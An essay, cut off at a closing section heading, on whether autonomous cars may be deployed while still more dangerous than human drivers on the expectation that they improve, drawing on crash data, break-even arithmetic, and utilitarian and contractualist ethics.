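# Deploying autonomous systems that are more dangerous at first because they are expected to improve

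## The argument for deploying early, and the terms it needs

An autonomous system carries out a task without a person controlling it from moment to moment. The self-driving car is the most familiar example and the one with the most data. Developers usually begin with supervised testing, in which the car drives itself on real roads with a trained human ready to take over, and later remove the human. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

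The argument for deploying a self-driving car while it still kills or injures more people than human drivers would is that experience on the road will make it safer sooner, and that the later gains will outweigh the early deaths. Most people would expect a developer to wait until the car is at least as safe as the drivers it replaces. Many lives are at stake either way, since road crashes killed 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

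RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) is an early statement of the argument. Nidhi Kalra, an information scientist at the American research institute, first published the commentary in USA Today on 31 January that year. Kalra asked what would happen if regulators allowed cars that were "not quite as safe as human drivers". There would be more crashes at first, but developers might use the experience to improve the cars rapidly. The cars might then match the average driver sooner than they otherwise would, and total deaths might be lower. Kalra offered this as a possibility and warned that the public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. The commentary also mentions a different reason, that people could do something more useful than drive. This argument accepts less safety in exchange for time, and would not require the cars to improve.

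The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised the underlying question a year before Kalra. In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, he complained that everyone was asking whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash, when the fundamental problem was how to balance caution against urgency in bringing the cars to market.

Spelled out, the argument for early deployment has five premises:

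1. The system is now more dangerous than the humans it would replace.
2. It will become safer than they are.
3. Putting it into use now will make that happen sooner.
4. The lives saved by getting there sooner will outnumber the lives lost on the way.
5. It is permissible to trade lives in this manner.

These call for different kinds of evidence. Crash records can show whether a system is worse than human drivers and whether it has been improving. Showing that early use speeds up improvement requires comparing what developers learn from driverless miles with what they would have learned from simulation and supervised testing, and that comparison is much harder to get. The balance of lives saved and lost has to be estimated with models. Whether early deployment is permissible is a moral question, although the law and the public's tolerance also limit what a developer can do.

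### Relative risk, parity and break-even

The *relative risk* of a system is its rate of harm divided by the human rate in comparable conditions. A system with a relative risk of 2 is twice as dangerous as people, and one with a relative risk of 0.5 is half as dangerous.

Present fleets differ widely on this measure. Boshouwers, in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, reports a calculation by the news outlet Electrek about Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, which had nine collisions in 500,000 miles between June and November 2025. Electrek put the human rate at about one per 200,000 miles, after allowing for unreported crashes. The robotaxis' relative risk was therefore 3.6, even with safety monitors on board who presumably prevented some collisions. Because nine is a small number, sampling error alone could put the true value anywhere from about 1.6 to 6.8, even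 if Electrek's allowance is right.

Waymo, by contrast, reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The argument for early deployment doesn't apply to such a fleet, because there are no early losses to make up for. The same may not be true of deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has long studied the safety of these cars, told The New Republic that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles before anyone knew how fatalities turned out.

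The remaining terms describe the effects of relative risk over time. If *h* is the human death rate per mile, *m* is the miles the fleet drives in a year, and *R* is its relative risk, then the fleet causes *h* × *m* × (*R* − 1) more deaths that year than human drivers would have caused over the same distance. The *parity point* is when *R* falls to 1. The *initial excess harm* is the extra deaths and injuries up to that point. After parity, the expression is negative, which means the fleet saves lives. The *break-even point* is when the lives saved since parity equal the initial excess harm.

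A hypothetical fleet drives a billion miles a year. RAND gives the American death rate as roughly one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would account for ten deaths a year over that distance. Suppose the fleet starts with a relative risk of 2, improves steadily by 0.5 a year, and levels off at 0.5. It reaches parity after two years and ten extra deaths, and breaks even after four and a half years. If it stops improving at 1.1 instead, it never reaches parity and causes one extra death a year for as long as it runs.

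Early deployment has to do more than break even, however, because the break-even point compares it with never deploying. The alternative is usually to keep the cars in supervised testing until they reach parity and release them then. If testing harms nobody extra and brings the same fleet to parity after three years instead of two, early deployment gains one year. At the fleet's eventual level of safety, that year saves five lives, but early deployment caused ten extra deaths before parity. Later success cannot make up the difference, because it comes under either policy. In this example, early deployment saves lives overall only if testing would have taken more than two years longer to reach parity.

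A developer can reduce the extra harm from early deployment by keeping the fleet small until its vehicles are as safe as human drivers. But a small fleet also provides less of the driving experience needed to improve the system.

### Three policies

Regulators could allow autonomous cars while they are still worse than human drivers, once they are slightly better, or only when they are nearly perfect. Kalra's 2016 commentary distinguishes these options, but much of the discussion since then has not. Much of the apparent support for deploying worse-than-human cars is actually support for deploying cars that are slightly better than human drivers.

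Kalra's own earlier position is an example. RAND's *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015) recommends allowing the cars on the road once they are safer than the average human driver. The best-known numbers on this policy come from a comparison by Kalra and a colleague, David Groves, which RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes. In their comparison, introducing cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than introducing nearly perfect cars two decades later. Because relative risk starts at 0.9, the cars cause no initial excess harm, so the comparison cannot show that any amount of such harm is worth accepting.

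A favourite analogy makes this confusion more likely. In the same RAND article, Kalra asks whether to allow the cars on the road "when they're like teenage drivers" or to wait until they match professionals. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra adds that society lets new human drivers out with fairly low skills because they have to be on the road to become good. Teenagers are worse than the average driver, so the analogy suggests deploying cars while they are worse, although the calculation it accompanies begins with cars that are already better.

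Another related claim is that anything that slows automation down harms the people who die in the meantime. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) calls this perhaps the strongest argument against research into the ethics of automated cars. One of its replies is that the cars' safety benefits are still speculative. The claim is plausible if the cars are already safer than human drivers. If they are more dangerous, delay saves lives in the short run and can lead to more deaths only by slowing down the learning that would make the cars safer.

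In practice, nobody can be sure at launch which policy they are following. A regulator who means to admit slightly better cars may find out later that they were worse. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which people want to know that a system is safe before allowing it onto the streets in large numbers, but only large driverless fleets produce the data that could show whether it is.

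### How a learning-based driving system improves

Engineers train neural networks on examples of driving instead of writing out every rule a modern self-driving car follows, and they improve the car mostly by changing the examples. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this cycle. A program called the Critic searches the records of driverless trips for poor driving. For each case it finds, Waymo generates a better response and adds it to the training data. The company then retrains the system, tests it in simulation, and releases it to the cars once a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. In a second cycle, run entirely in simulation, the software drives, receives rewards or penalties for the result, and adjusts.

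Rare events matter most here. A system that has driven millions of miles has little left to learn from ordinary traffic, and the remaining danger lies in situations that one car might meet once in years. A fleet meets them every week, and the lessons can be used to improve every car. On 11 December 2023, Waymo's cars had two minor incidents in Phoenix in what the company called a rare scenario. By 12 January, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the whole fleet had new software. The comparison with teenagers understates this advantage, because a human driver who learns from a scraped bumper doesn't pass the lesson on to other drivers.

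The same mechanism can also spread a fault to thousands of cars within weeks, whereas a human driver's bad habit stays with that driver. On 20 August 2025 Waymo completed a software release meant to improve how its cars predict what other road users will do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, describes an unforeseen result. When a car was waiting behind or beside a stopped school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out. All 3,067 cars with the software had the defect. Police issued 12 citations before Waymo finished replacing the software on 17 November, and nobody was hurt.

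The repair was less certain than it looked. Waymo believed its new software made its cars better than humans around school buses, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told the regulator of five more incidents that November, after the company had announced its fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus, a reminder that human drivers also make this mistake.

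Some fixes involve no learning. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA (2026) lists the interim remedy as tighter weather limits on where the cars operate and updated maps. This lowers the fleet's crash rate, but a fair estimate of relative risk would then have to exclude the same weather from the human crash rate too.

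The weakest-supported part of the argument is how much of the improvement depends on driverless use. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that nothing replaces miles with no human in the car, since a safety driver may handle the situations that the system needs to face. Waymo has the most such miles, and an interest in their value. The same document also mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, and Waymo (2026) describes a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar data for events such as a vehicle coming the wrong way, so that the software can practise them before a car meets one. More importantly, Waymo says it releases software only after its safety review. Its experience is evidence that driverless miles are valuable, but its account gives no reason to think that a developer has to begin collecting them while relative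 risk is still above 1.

### Assumed, projected and demonstrated improvement

People who say that a system "will get better" may mean that its improvement is assumed, projected or demonstrated. *Assumed improvement* is a fall in risk expected on general grounds, as when a learner driver's parents expect her to drive better next year because most learners do. *Projected improvement* is forecast from a stated model and the learner's own record. For example, her instructor might fit a curve to the number of mistakes she made in each of 15 lessons and forecast fewer than three by the twentieth; her results in that lesson can show the forecast was wrong. Her improvement is *demonstrated* if her average fell from 12 mistakes over her first five lessons to four over her latest five, and the drop is well beyond the usual variation between lessons.

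Scientific American reported Kalra's view that self-driving cars should be able to improve very quickly. That improvement was assumed, as are the improvement rates in RAND's model. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) states that the user supplies a hypothesis about how fast safety will change and the model calculates the resulting deaths. The model does not predict the rate of change itself.

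Improvement is hard to demonstrate. Boshouwers is somewhat encouraged that only two of Tesla's nine collisions happened in the last two of the six months. But if the cars had driven the same distance each month and not improved at all, there would still be a nearly 40% chance of two or fewer collisions in those two months. Waymo has far more data, but its published totals are better evidence that risk is low than that it is falling. Waymo put the reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries at 92% after 170 million miles, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put it at 94% after 220 million, and the latest figure is 95%. The reduction in injury crashes of all kinds was 82% each time. Each total includes all the miles in the one before, so a recent change in either direction would barely affect it.

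### Positive risk balance

The best-known standard that early deployment would have to meet, or get around, comes from Germany. The federal Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held that licensing an automated system is unjustifiable unless it "promises to produce at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and *positive risk balance* is now the usual name for the requirement that an automated vehicle cause no more harm than comparable human driving.

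A defender of early deployment could use the word "promises" to argue that a car with a relative risk of 2 satisfies the rule, because it promises less harm in the long run. The commission probably did not mean that, since another of its rules forbids deploying self-learning systems unless they already meet the safety requirements for functions that control the vehicle.

Meeting the standard may not be enough either. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object to using it as the only test, partly because a comparable human baseline is hard to establish and partly because a favourable total shows little about particular dangers or who bears them. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, and in many of them the cars got in the way of emergency crews. Crash rates don't count delays to fire engines. Eleven of the 74 incidents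 occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

A *risk transfer* is a change that lowers total risk but raises it for some group, such as one neighbourhood, cyclists rather than people in cars, or people alive now rather than people later. Early deployment shifts risk onto people alive now by design, because the extra danger falls on whoever shares the road with the cars before they reach parity, and most of the benefit goes to those who travel afterwards.

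## Whether lives saved later can justify deaths now

Consequentialists judge a policy by its results alone. Utilitarians, the most familiar consequentialists, add up the good and harm to everyone and count each person equally. They give a death this year the same weight as a death in 20 years, so they would choose whichever policy leads to fewer deaths, even if that means deploying early and endangering people now for the benefit of people later.

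### The cost of a day's delay

Brad Templeton, who once worked on Google's self-driving car project, estimates in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* (2018) that delaying safe self-driving cars by a year would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 deaths in the United States and between 300,000 and a million worldwide. He also gives a daily figure of 30 to 80 deaths in the United States and 1,000 elsewhere. Eighty deaths a day would be 29,000 a year, which is more than his yearly estimate, but his argument depends only on the order of magnitude.

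These numbers come from an assumption about growth. In Templeton's example, the fleet starts at 0.25% of its eventual size and doubles every year, so it takes nine or ten years to reach full size. Launching a year late delays every later stage of growth by a year. The delay therefore loses as many lives as a full-sized fleet would save in a year, however small the fleet is at launch.

Templeton then imagines a car 80 times as dangerous as a human driver, which kills one person every million miles, or 100 people in its first 100 million miles. Human drivers would have killed one or two people over that distance, so the early cars cause about 99 extra deaths. The mature version kills one person every 500 million miles. If the full-sized fleet drives a trillion miles a year, it kills 2,000 people a year where human drivers would have killed 12,500, saving 10,500 lives. Early use would make up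 for the extra deaths if it brought the full-sized fleet forward by only three and a half days.

But 100 million miles is a small test programme, and the early losses stay small only if the cars improve before the fleet grows. On Templeton's growth curve, a fleet that will eventually drive a trillion miles a year drives 2.5 billion in its first year. If its cars were still 80 times as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill 2,500 people that year, and early use would have to bring the full-sized fleet forward by nearly three months to offset those deaths. If they stayed that dangerous for three years while the fleet kept doubling, they would cause more than 17,000 excess deaths, and the full-sized fleet would have to arrive about 20 months sooner.

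Templeton doesn't recommend launching a car that is worse than human drivers. He wants developers to use safety drivers, take special care around pedestrians and cyclists, and use test tracks and simulation for any work that can be done there just as quickly. In 2018 he thought nobody was considering deploying such a car commercially, although his arithmetic made the idea less outrageous than it sounded.

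The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer and his research assistant, Tse Yip Fai, are more guarded. In a 2023 essay, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Self-driving cars raise issue of AI ethics as well as road safety*, they write that even if the latest driverless cars were less safe than the average driver, "it could be argued" that using them now would save many more lives in the long run. They don't say whether they accept the argument.

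Several of Templeton's assumptions are open to doubt. A reader asked him for evidence that releasing the cars earlier would get them into wide use earlier. Templeton replied that it was a logical argument, and that the iPhone would hardly have spread as far by 2012 if Apple had launched it two years later. That is plausible, but a better car launched later might spread faster and make up some of the time. The same reader pointed out that the first robotaxis mostly replace taxi drivers, who probably drive drunk less often than other motorists. Templeton himself mentions that human drivers may become safer as ordinary cars get automatic braking and similar aids.

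Each of these points reduces the benefit, but probably not a hundredfold. The public backlash that Kalra warned of could do more damage. If deaths from early deployment delayed the whole industry by a few months, early deployment would cause more deaths than it prevented.

### A right not to be endangered

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue instead that it is unethical to sell driverless cars as long as they are no safer than human drivers, because people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to endanger others who haven't agreed to it. They cite the strong public support for drunk-driving laws as a sign that people resent dangers that aren't necessary for the benefits of travel. By the same reasoning, they conclude that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars are safer.

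Bhargava and Berkey state the principle behind this more exactly in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. If two ways of achieving something are equally available, effective and costly, people must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk. Bhargava and Berkey would count even a 5 or 10% increase in the risk of death or serious injury as significant if it fell on a large population. Like Sparrow and Howard, they are mainly concerned with a future in which human driving is the riskier choice, but they add that there would be strong reasons to keep self-driving cars off the road if the cars turned out to be less safe.

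A defender of early deployment can reply that a ride in an immature self-driving car achieves more than a ride with a human driver. Both get the passenger home, but the self-driving car also gives the developer experience that can improve every car in the fleet. This is a good reply, but the developer may have safer ways to gain that experience. If supervised testing and simulation would teach the developer as much in the same time, removing the human driver is needlessly dangerous.

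Waymo's record weakens the reply further, because the company already reports far fewer injuries than human drivers cause. In 2018 a developer could say that its dangerous prototypes might make safe self-driving cars possible, but a developer that puts worse-than-human cars on the road in 2026 can say only that it may make safe ones cheaper or more widespread. That could still save many lives, because a cheap robotaxi replaces more human driving than an expensive one, but the developer would have to save them by improving on the service Waymo already provides.

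Templeton argues that objections like Sparrow and Howard's hold developers to a double standard. In *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* (2019), he lists dangers that people already impose on one another for small benefits. They drive while tired, on icy roads and as newly licensed teenagers, and pizza chains send drivers out so that customers don't have to cook. He argues that it would be strange to forbid similar risks when the benefit is a permanent fall in road deaths. This is convincing for prototypes with attentive safety drivers, which Templeton believes are no more dangerous than ordinary traffic. It is much less convincing for a car with a relative risk of 5. If a pizza chain's drivers killed five times as many people per mile as other motorists, few people would defend the chain on the grounds that all driving is risky.

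Sparrow and Howard also concede a point that helps defenders of early deployment. Because a minority of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, a self-driving car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. A consequentialist would allow it as soon as it lowered the death toll. Someone closer to Kant, who held that each person must be treated as an end, might wait until it was safer than most drivers, or even than the best. Sparrow and Howard think governments should lean towards the utilitarian answer, since waiting for the best would endanger many people to spare a few.

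If a government may trade some people's safety for other people's in this way, it isn't obvious why the gains and losses must fall within a single year. At least one relevant difference is that a car safer than the average driver can start to reduce deaths the day it replaces one, whereas a more dangerous car causes extra deaths first and the later reduction is only a forecast.

### Discounting a benefit that may never come

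Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe early deployment as a transfer of risk between present and future road users, and call the decision to deploy early ethically controversial. They refer to an earlier article by Widen, a law professor, for the ethics: *Automated Vehicles, Moral Hazards & The "AV Problem"* (2023). They also ask what discount rate to apply to the future benefits, given the time value of money and the possibility that the benefits won't materialise.

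A discount rate reduces the value of something for each year one has to wait for it. Saving 1,000 lives in 20 years counts for as much as saving 554 now at a rate of 3% a year, or 258 at 7%. If there is a one-in-five chance of saving them, those figures fall to 111 and 52, so the lives saved later would outweigh 100 deaths today at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

Discounting future deaths only because they happen later is hard to defend. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in 2046 because it can earn interest. That reason doesn't apply to lives, so a utilitarian who counts everyone equally has no reason to count a death in 2046 as a quarter of a death now. Medicine or better roads might by then have saved some of the same people more cheaply, which may be an indirect reason for some discount, but it is clearer to include those possibilities in the forecast.

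The lives saved later must be discounted for the chance of failure, and Templeton accepts this. He writes that if nobody ever makes a car safer than human drivers, the harm done along the way was all for nothing. But his figures are 99 early deaths and 10,500 lives saved for each year gained, so even a 1% chance of gaining one year is enough to break even.

However, the relevant probability is the chance that this particular developer's dangerous phase makes self-driving cars succeed sooner, not the chance that they succeed at all. Suppose the technology has an 80% chance of success, this developer has a 20% chance of contributing to it, and its early driverless miles have a 20% chance of having made the difference. The combined chance of about 3% would still be enough in Templeton's example, but not with a fleet that drives 2.5 billion miles in its first year at the same level of danger.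 One reader of Templeton's 2019 essay argued that Uber's testing had no benefit because Uber was never going to be the first to build a working car. Templeton's ironic reply implied that no one can tell in advance which teams will fail.

### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualists object to adding up different people's gains and losses. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an action is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that people can object to a principle only on their own behalf and cannot pool their complaints. An objection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else much more. On this view, it is wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of them would suffer anything comparable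 to losing his life.

Few policies are certain to kill a particular person, and contractualists disagree about how to deal with risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes an example from Johann Frick, whose *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) is central to this debate. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives every child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will die.

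Frick compares the children's prospects *ex ante*, before anyone knows how things will turn out. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 9.99. Someone who cared only about one child, whichever child that was, would choose the risky vaccine for her. Doctors who chose it could tell each family afterwards that it was the best choice for their child given what was known at the time.

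An *ex post* contractualist looks instead at the outcome that the doctors should expect. Some child who could have lived with a paralysed leg will almost certainly die, and no child would lose as much under the safer vaccine. On this view, giving the risky vaccine is therefore wrong. Scanlon originally counted complaints this way but later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

A 30-year-old who shares the road with a dangerous early fleet is in much the same position as the children. She takes a small risk and can expect to live long enough to benefit when the fleet improves, while someone much older cannot.

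### An 80-year-old pedestrian

Templeton's 2019 essay measures danger in *micromorts*, or one-in-a-million chances of dying. The average American's risk of dying in a road crash is currently a little over 100 micromorts a year. Suppose a developer runs an early fleet for five years in a city of a million people, and it adds ten micromorts a year to each resident's risk, killing about 50 people. Suppose also that fifteen years after the launch, safe self-driving cars halve road risk across the country, from 100 micromorts a year to 50, two years sooner than they would have without the early fleet.

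A 30-year-old in the city takes on 50 micromorts and later avoids 100, so her overall risk falls by 50. An 80-year-old who goes everywhere on foot takes on perhaps 40, since she may die of something else during the five years. If she has a one in ten chance of living until the benefit arrives, it is worth only ten micromorts to her, so her overall risk rises by 30. Counting years of life instead of deaths makes her position worse, because she has more years to lose at 80 than she could gain at 95.

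Early deployment can't be justified to this pedestrian as being in her own interest. Under Frick's approach it may still be permissible, because her complaint has to be compared with other people's. A 30-year-old in another city faces none of the early danger but would face an extra 100 micromorts if the developer waited. That person's complaint against waiting is stronger than the pedestrian's complaint against early deployment, so the developer may go ahead.

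The answer changes if the early fleet brings the safe cars forward by only one month. Everyone alive when they arrive has a risk of death about four micromorts lower, while the pedestrian's risk still rises by about 40. Across 340 million Americans, that reduction would save roughly 1,400 lives, against 50 deaths in the city. A utilitarian would accept that exchange, but a contractualist who compares prospects one person at a time would reject it, because no one's risk falls by as much as the pedestrian's rises.

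If complaints are counted ex post, the pedestrian's complaint is that she is one of the 50 people who die, not that she faced a risk of 40 micromorts. In one of Endörfer's cases, debris from passing aircraft injures people who never fly, and ex post their injuries outweigh any one passenger's interest in travelling. Early deployment differs from air travel because, if the developer waits, some motorist dies whom a safe car would have saved, and he loses as much as the pedestrian does. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally serious claims, at least when deciding whom to rescue. An ex post contractualist could therefore accept early deployment.

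However, the motorist's death has to be as foreseeable as the pedestrian's. Endörfer suggests treating a harm as foreseeable when it is almost certain to happen to somebody. The early harm clearly meets this standard, with 50 expected deaths in the city. The later deaths meet it only if there is good evidence that early use will speed up progress. If the improvement is merely assumed, the pedestrian's complaint counts in full, but the motorist's has to be reduced by the chance that waiting would have made no difference to him.

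Both approaches have serious problems. Elizabeth Ashford objects that counting complaints ex post would forbid too much, since many ordinary activities will eventually kill someone who gets nothing from them. Endörfer mostly agrees, though he thinks compensation can make the approach less restrictive than its critics suppose.

Rüger objects to Frick with a case in which a villain has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them made of ordinary glass. The villain will either fire at that box and kill the person inside, or fire at the other 25 and leave those people with a mild disfigurement that lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, a contractualist saves that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is slightly higher with the single fatal shot (9.62 rather than 9.52), so Frick's approach favors it. Rüger cannot see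 why hiding who is in the weak box should make it right to let that person die.

Self-driving cars can present the same difficulty. Singer and Tse mention that the cars appear to detect pedestrians with darker skin less reliably. Until someone tests for such a fault, the danger seems to fall evenly on all pedestrians. Once someone finds it, the group at greater risk has a much stronger complaint, although the cars are no more dangerous than before. A developer who wants to satisfy Frick's test therefore seems to have a reason not to look. Frick's likely reply is that ignorance is an excuse only when finding out would take more effort or money than anyone could reasonably ask. Testing a car's cameras on different kinds of pedestrian costs very little compared with building a fleet.

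Tomi Francis rejects the usual versions of both approaches. The first favours identified victims too heavily over statistical ones, according to Francis, and the second fails to respect the separateness of persons. Francis argues that it is sometimes right to prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people instead of certain harm of the same kind to a few. This leaves more room for early deployment, because it allows large numbers of small risks of death to add up.

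Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, proposes a different test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary traffic comes fairly close to meeting this condition, because most of the people it endangers also use the roads or depend on others who do. Deploying a more dangerous system now for the sake of later safety does not meet it for a pedestrian who will be 95 when the benefits begin.

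The developer can do something about that by offering her cheap rides now, which may be worth a good deal to someone who no longer drives, and by keeping the cars slow on the streets where she walks. It can also promise compensation. Endörfer thinks Frick's kind of contractualism cannot explain why an injured person should be compensated for the whole injury. If only her prospects before the event matter, a payment for a tiny risk would seem to be enough, which he considers callous. Full compensation would greatly help a pedestrian who loses a leg, but if she dies, it can help only her family.

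### Whether the victims are a means

Many people who accept that a good result can outweigh a harm still object to using someone to achieve it. Templeton illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. He reports that up to 90% of people say they would divert it. Almost nobody would cut up a passer-by to provide organs for five patients, although the numbers are the same. One explanation is that the surgeon needs the passer-by's body, whereas the bystander's plan would work even better if nobody were on the other track.

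Early deployment looks worse in this light than ordinary driving, because its advocates say the cars learn from their mistakes. Templeton writes that taking risks and making mistakes is in many cases the only way to find and fix a problem. If a fatal crash supplies the data that makes the next version safer, the person killed seems to have contributed to the result in the same way as the organ donor.

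The comparison fails in one respect, because the developer's plan does not require the pedestrian to die. If she jumps clear, the developer learns nearly as much from the near miss and is glad that she is alive. Waymo's system for finding poor driving, for example, searches trips in which nobody was hurt, and those vastly outnumber the crashes.

It is harder to say that the developer doesn't use the pedestrian at all. A pizza chain would be happy to deliver on empty streets, but a developer that sends driverless cars into traffic to learn how they cope with unpredictable people needs those people to be there. Although her death is a side effect, the developer's method depends on exposing her to danger. People used this way are usually entitled to a say in it, and medical research has well-developed rules about consent.

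One reply is that the developer could run an ordinary taxi service, in which the danger to pedestrians is a by-product of transporting paying passengers and the data is incidental. This works for a car that is as safe as a human driver, because the service would be acceptable even if nobody learned anything from it. But if the car is twice as dangerous as a human driver, only the learning could justify running it, so the developer cannot treat the learning as incidental.

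Developers could also collect the data without giving the car control. A reader of Templeton's 2018 essay suggested that a human could drive while the software recorded how other people behaved. Pedestrians would then face no more danger than they already do, but developers would not learn how people respond to the software's own driving. Templeton answered that every serious team considered road testing essential. However, he was referring to tests with safety drivers, which are very different from driverless use at twice the human death rate.

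### Whether delay kills

Templeton writes that a day's delay will "condemn" people to death, although he adds that reckless human drivers will do the killing. The word matters because most people think it is worse to kill than to let die. If delaying counts as killing, both policies involve killing and it seems natural to choose the one that kills fewer people, but early deployment needs a stronger justification if delaying only lets people die.

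A developer that keeps its cars in testing leaves motorists in the same danger as if the company had never existed. It doesn't kill those who crash in the meantime. At worst, it fails to rescue them as soon as it might have. Knocking down a pedestrian on the way to a rescue is quite different from setting out late, even if more people drown because of the delay.

A government that forbids a working safety technology does more than fail to help, just as someone who holds back a lifeguard does more than watch a swimmer drown. Templeton makes a similar complaint about drug approval, which he believes saves thousands of people from harmful drugs while many more die waiting for effective ones. But the lifeguard comparison assumes that the rescue is safe for everybody else. If the lifeguard would have to drive through a crowd to reach the water, holding him back protects the crowd. A ban on self-driving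 cars is like protecting that crowd while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but once they are safer, it is like preventing a safe rescue.

The strongest argument against relying on the distinction between killing and letting die is that governments are already involved in the deaths that human drivers cause, as well as those that machines cause. They build the roads, license the drivers and set speed limits that they know will lead to thousands of deaths. It would be odd for them to take responsibility for deaths caused by machines but for none of those caused by human drivers. Templeton adds that anyone who prefers caution should at least consider how many lives are at stake, which he estimates to be a very large number. Even people who think killing is much worse than letting die usually accept that the difference stops being decisive when enough lives are at stake.

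Templeton describes asking a friend whether it would be reasonable for 100 people to die in testing if deployment saved a million. The friend clearly said it would not. Templeton thinks people would answer differently if asked about a very small increase in risk for everyone. He is probably right, and the smaller risk is a fair description before the cars are launched. But if the increase is spread over enough people, both questions describe the same 100 deaths, so the choice of wording cannot show that those deaths are acceptable. Koopman and Widen observe that the law gives no "coupon for one free homicide" to someone who has already saved a thousand lives.

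The trolley problem also leaves out most of the options. Streetsblog's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) objects to presenting robotaxi deaths as a choice between one person and five, and says more than $100 billion has been staked on the promise of the cars. Other measures can save lives while the cars improve. Sparrow and Howard mention lower speed limits, and Templeton mentions automatic braking. A government that has tried neither cannot easily argue that it must accept early deaths from driverless cars because people are dying on the roads.

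### Harm that someone can stop

Deploying the cars early means accepting deaths in order to find out whether the cars will improve. Even a utilitarian should agree to this only if the number of early deaths is limited and the deployment can be stopped.

Suppose a fleet of autonomous cars causes ten extra deaths a year and has a one-in-ten chance of improving so much that it saves 1,000 lives overall. The expected gain is 100 lives. If the regulator withdraws a failing fleet after two years, failure causes 20 extra deaths. Failure has a 90% probability, so the expected loss is 18 lives, and deployment is worth the risk on these figures. If nobody can withdraw the fleet and it runs for 50 years, failure causes 500 extra deaths. The expected loss is then 450 lives, which makes deployment a very bad gamble even though the cars are just as dangerous and just as likely to improve as in the first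 case.

The policy of deploying the cars early has to be reversible, and it is easiest to reverse while the fleet is small. Sparrow and Howard expect people to lose their driving skills as machines take over, and many to stop owning cars. After that, a city that discovered a serious problem with its robotaxis couldn't simply have everyone drive again. It should therefore find out whether the cars are improving before people depend on them.

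The size of the fleet also limits how much harm it can do at once, since cars with the same software can all fail together. Koopman and Widen give the examples of a defective update, a power cut that disables traffic signals, and an overloaded mobile network. An average death rate is a poor guide to the risk of such events, because the fleet might drive safely for years and then have many serious crashes in one afternoon. This would be a disaster for one or two cities if the fleet had 3,000 cars, but with 30 million it could kill more people in a day than the gradual improvement had saved in years.

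These conditions are harder to meet with some other kinds of AI. The World Economic Forum's *AI's trolley problem can lead us to surprising conclusions* (2022) extends the argument from self-driving cars to other learning machines. It says their errors might eventually cause hundreds of thousands of deaths that human involvement could have prevented, but predicts that the machines will prevent more deaths than they cause if society adopts them responsibly.

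In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argued for releasing successively more powerful general-purpose AI systems so that developers could learn from experience and society would have time to adapt. Like Templeton's argument, this one holds that small early problems help to prevent large later ones. It is most persuasive for mistakes that are limited in scale and that the company can correct, such as wrong or offensive answers. It is much weaker if one misuse of a model could kill thousands of people, or if copies of the model are beyond its developer's reach. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in the same document, saying that if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

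## What models of early and late deployment show

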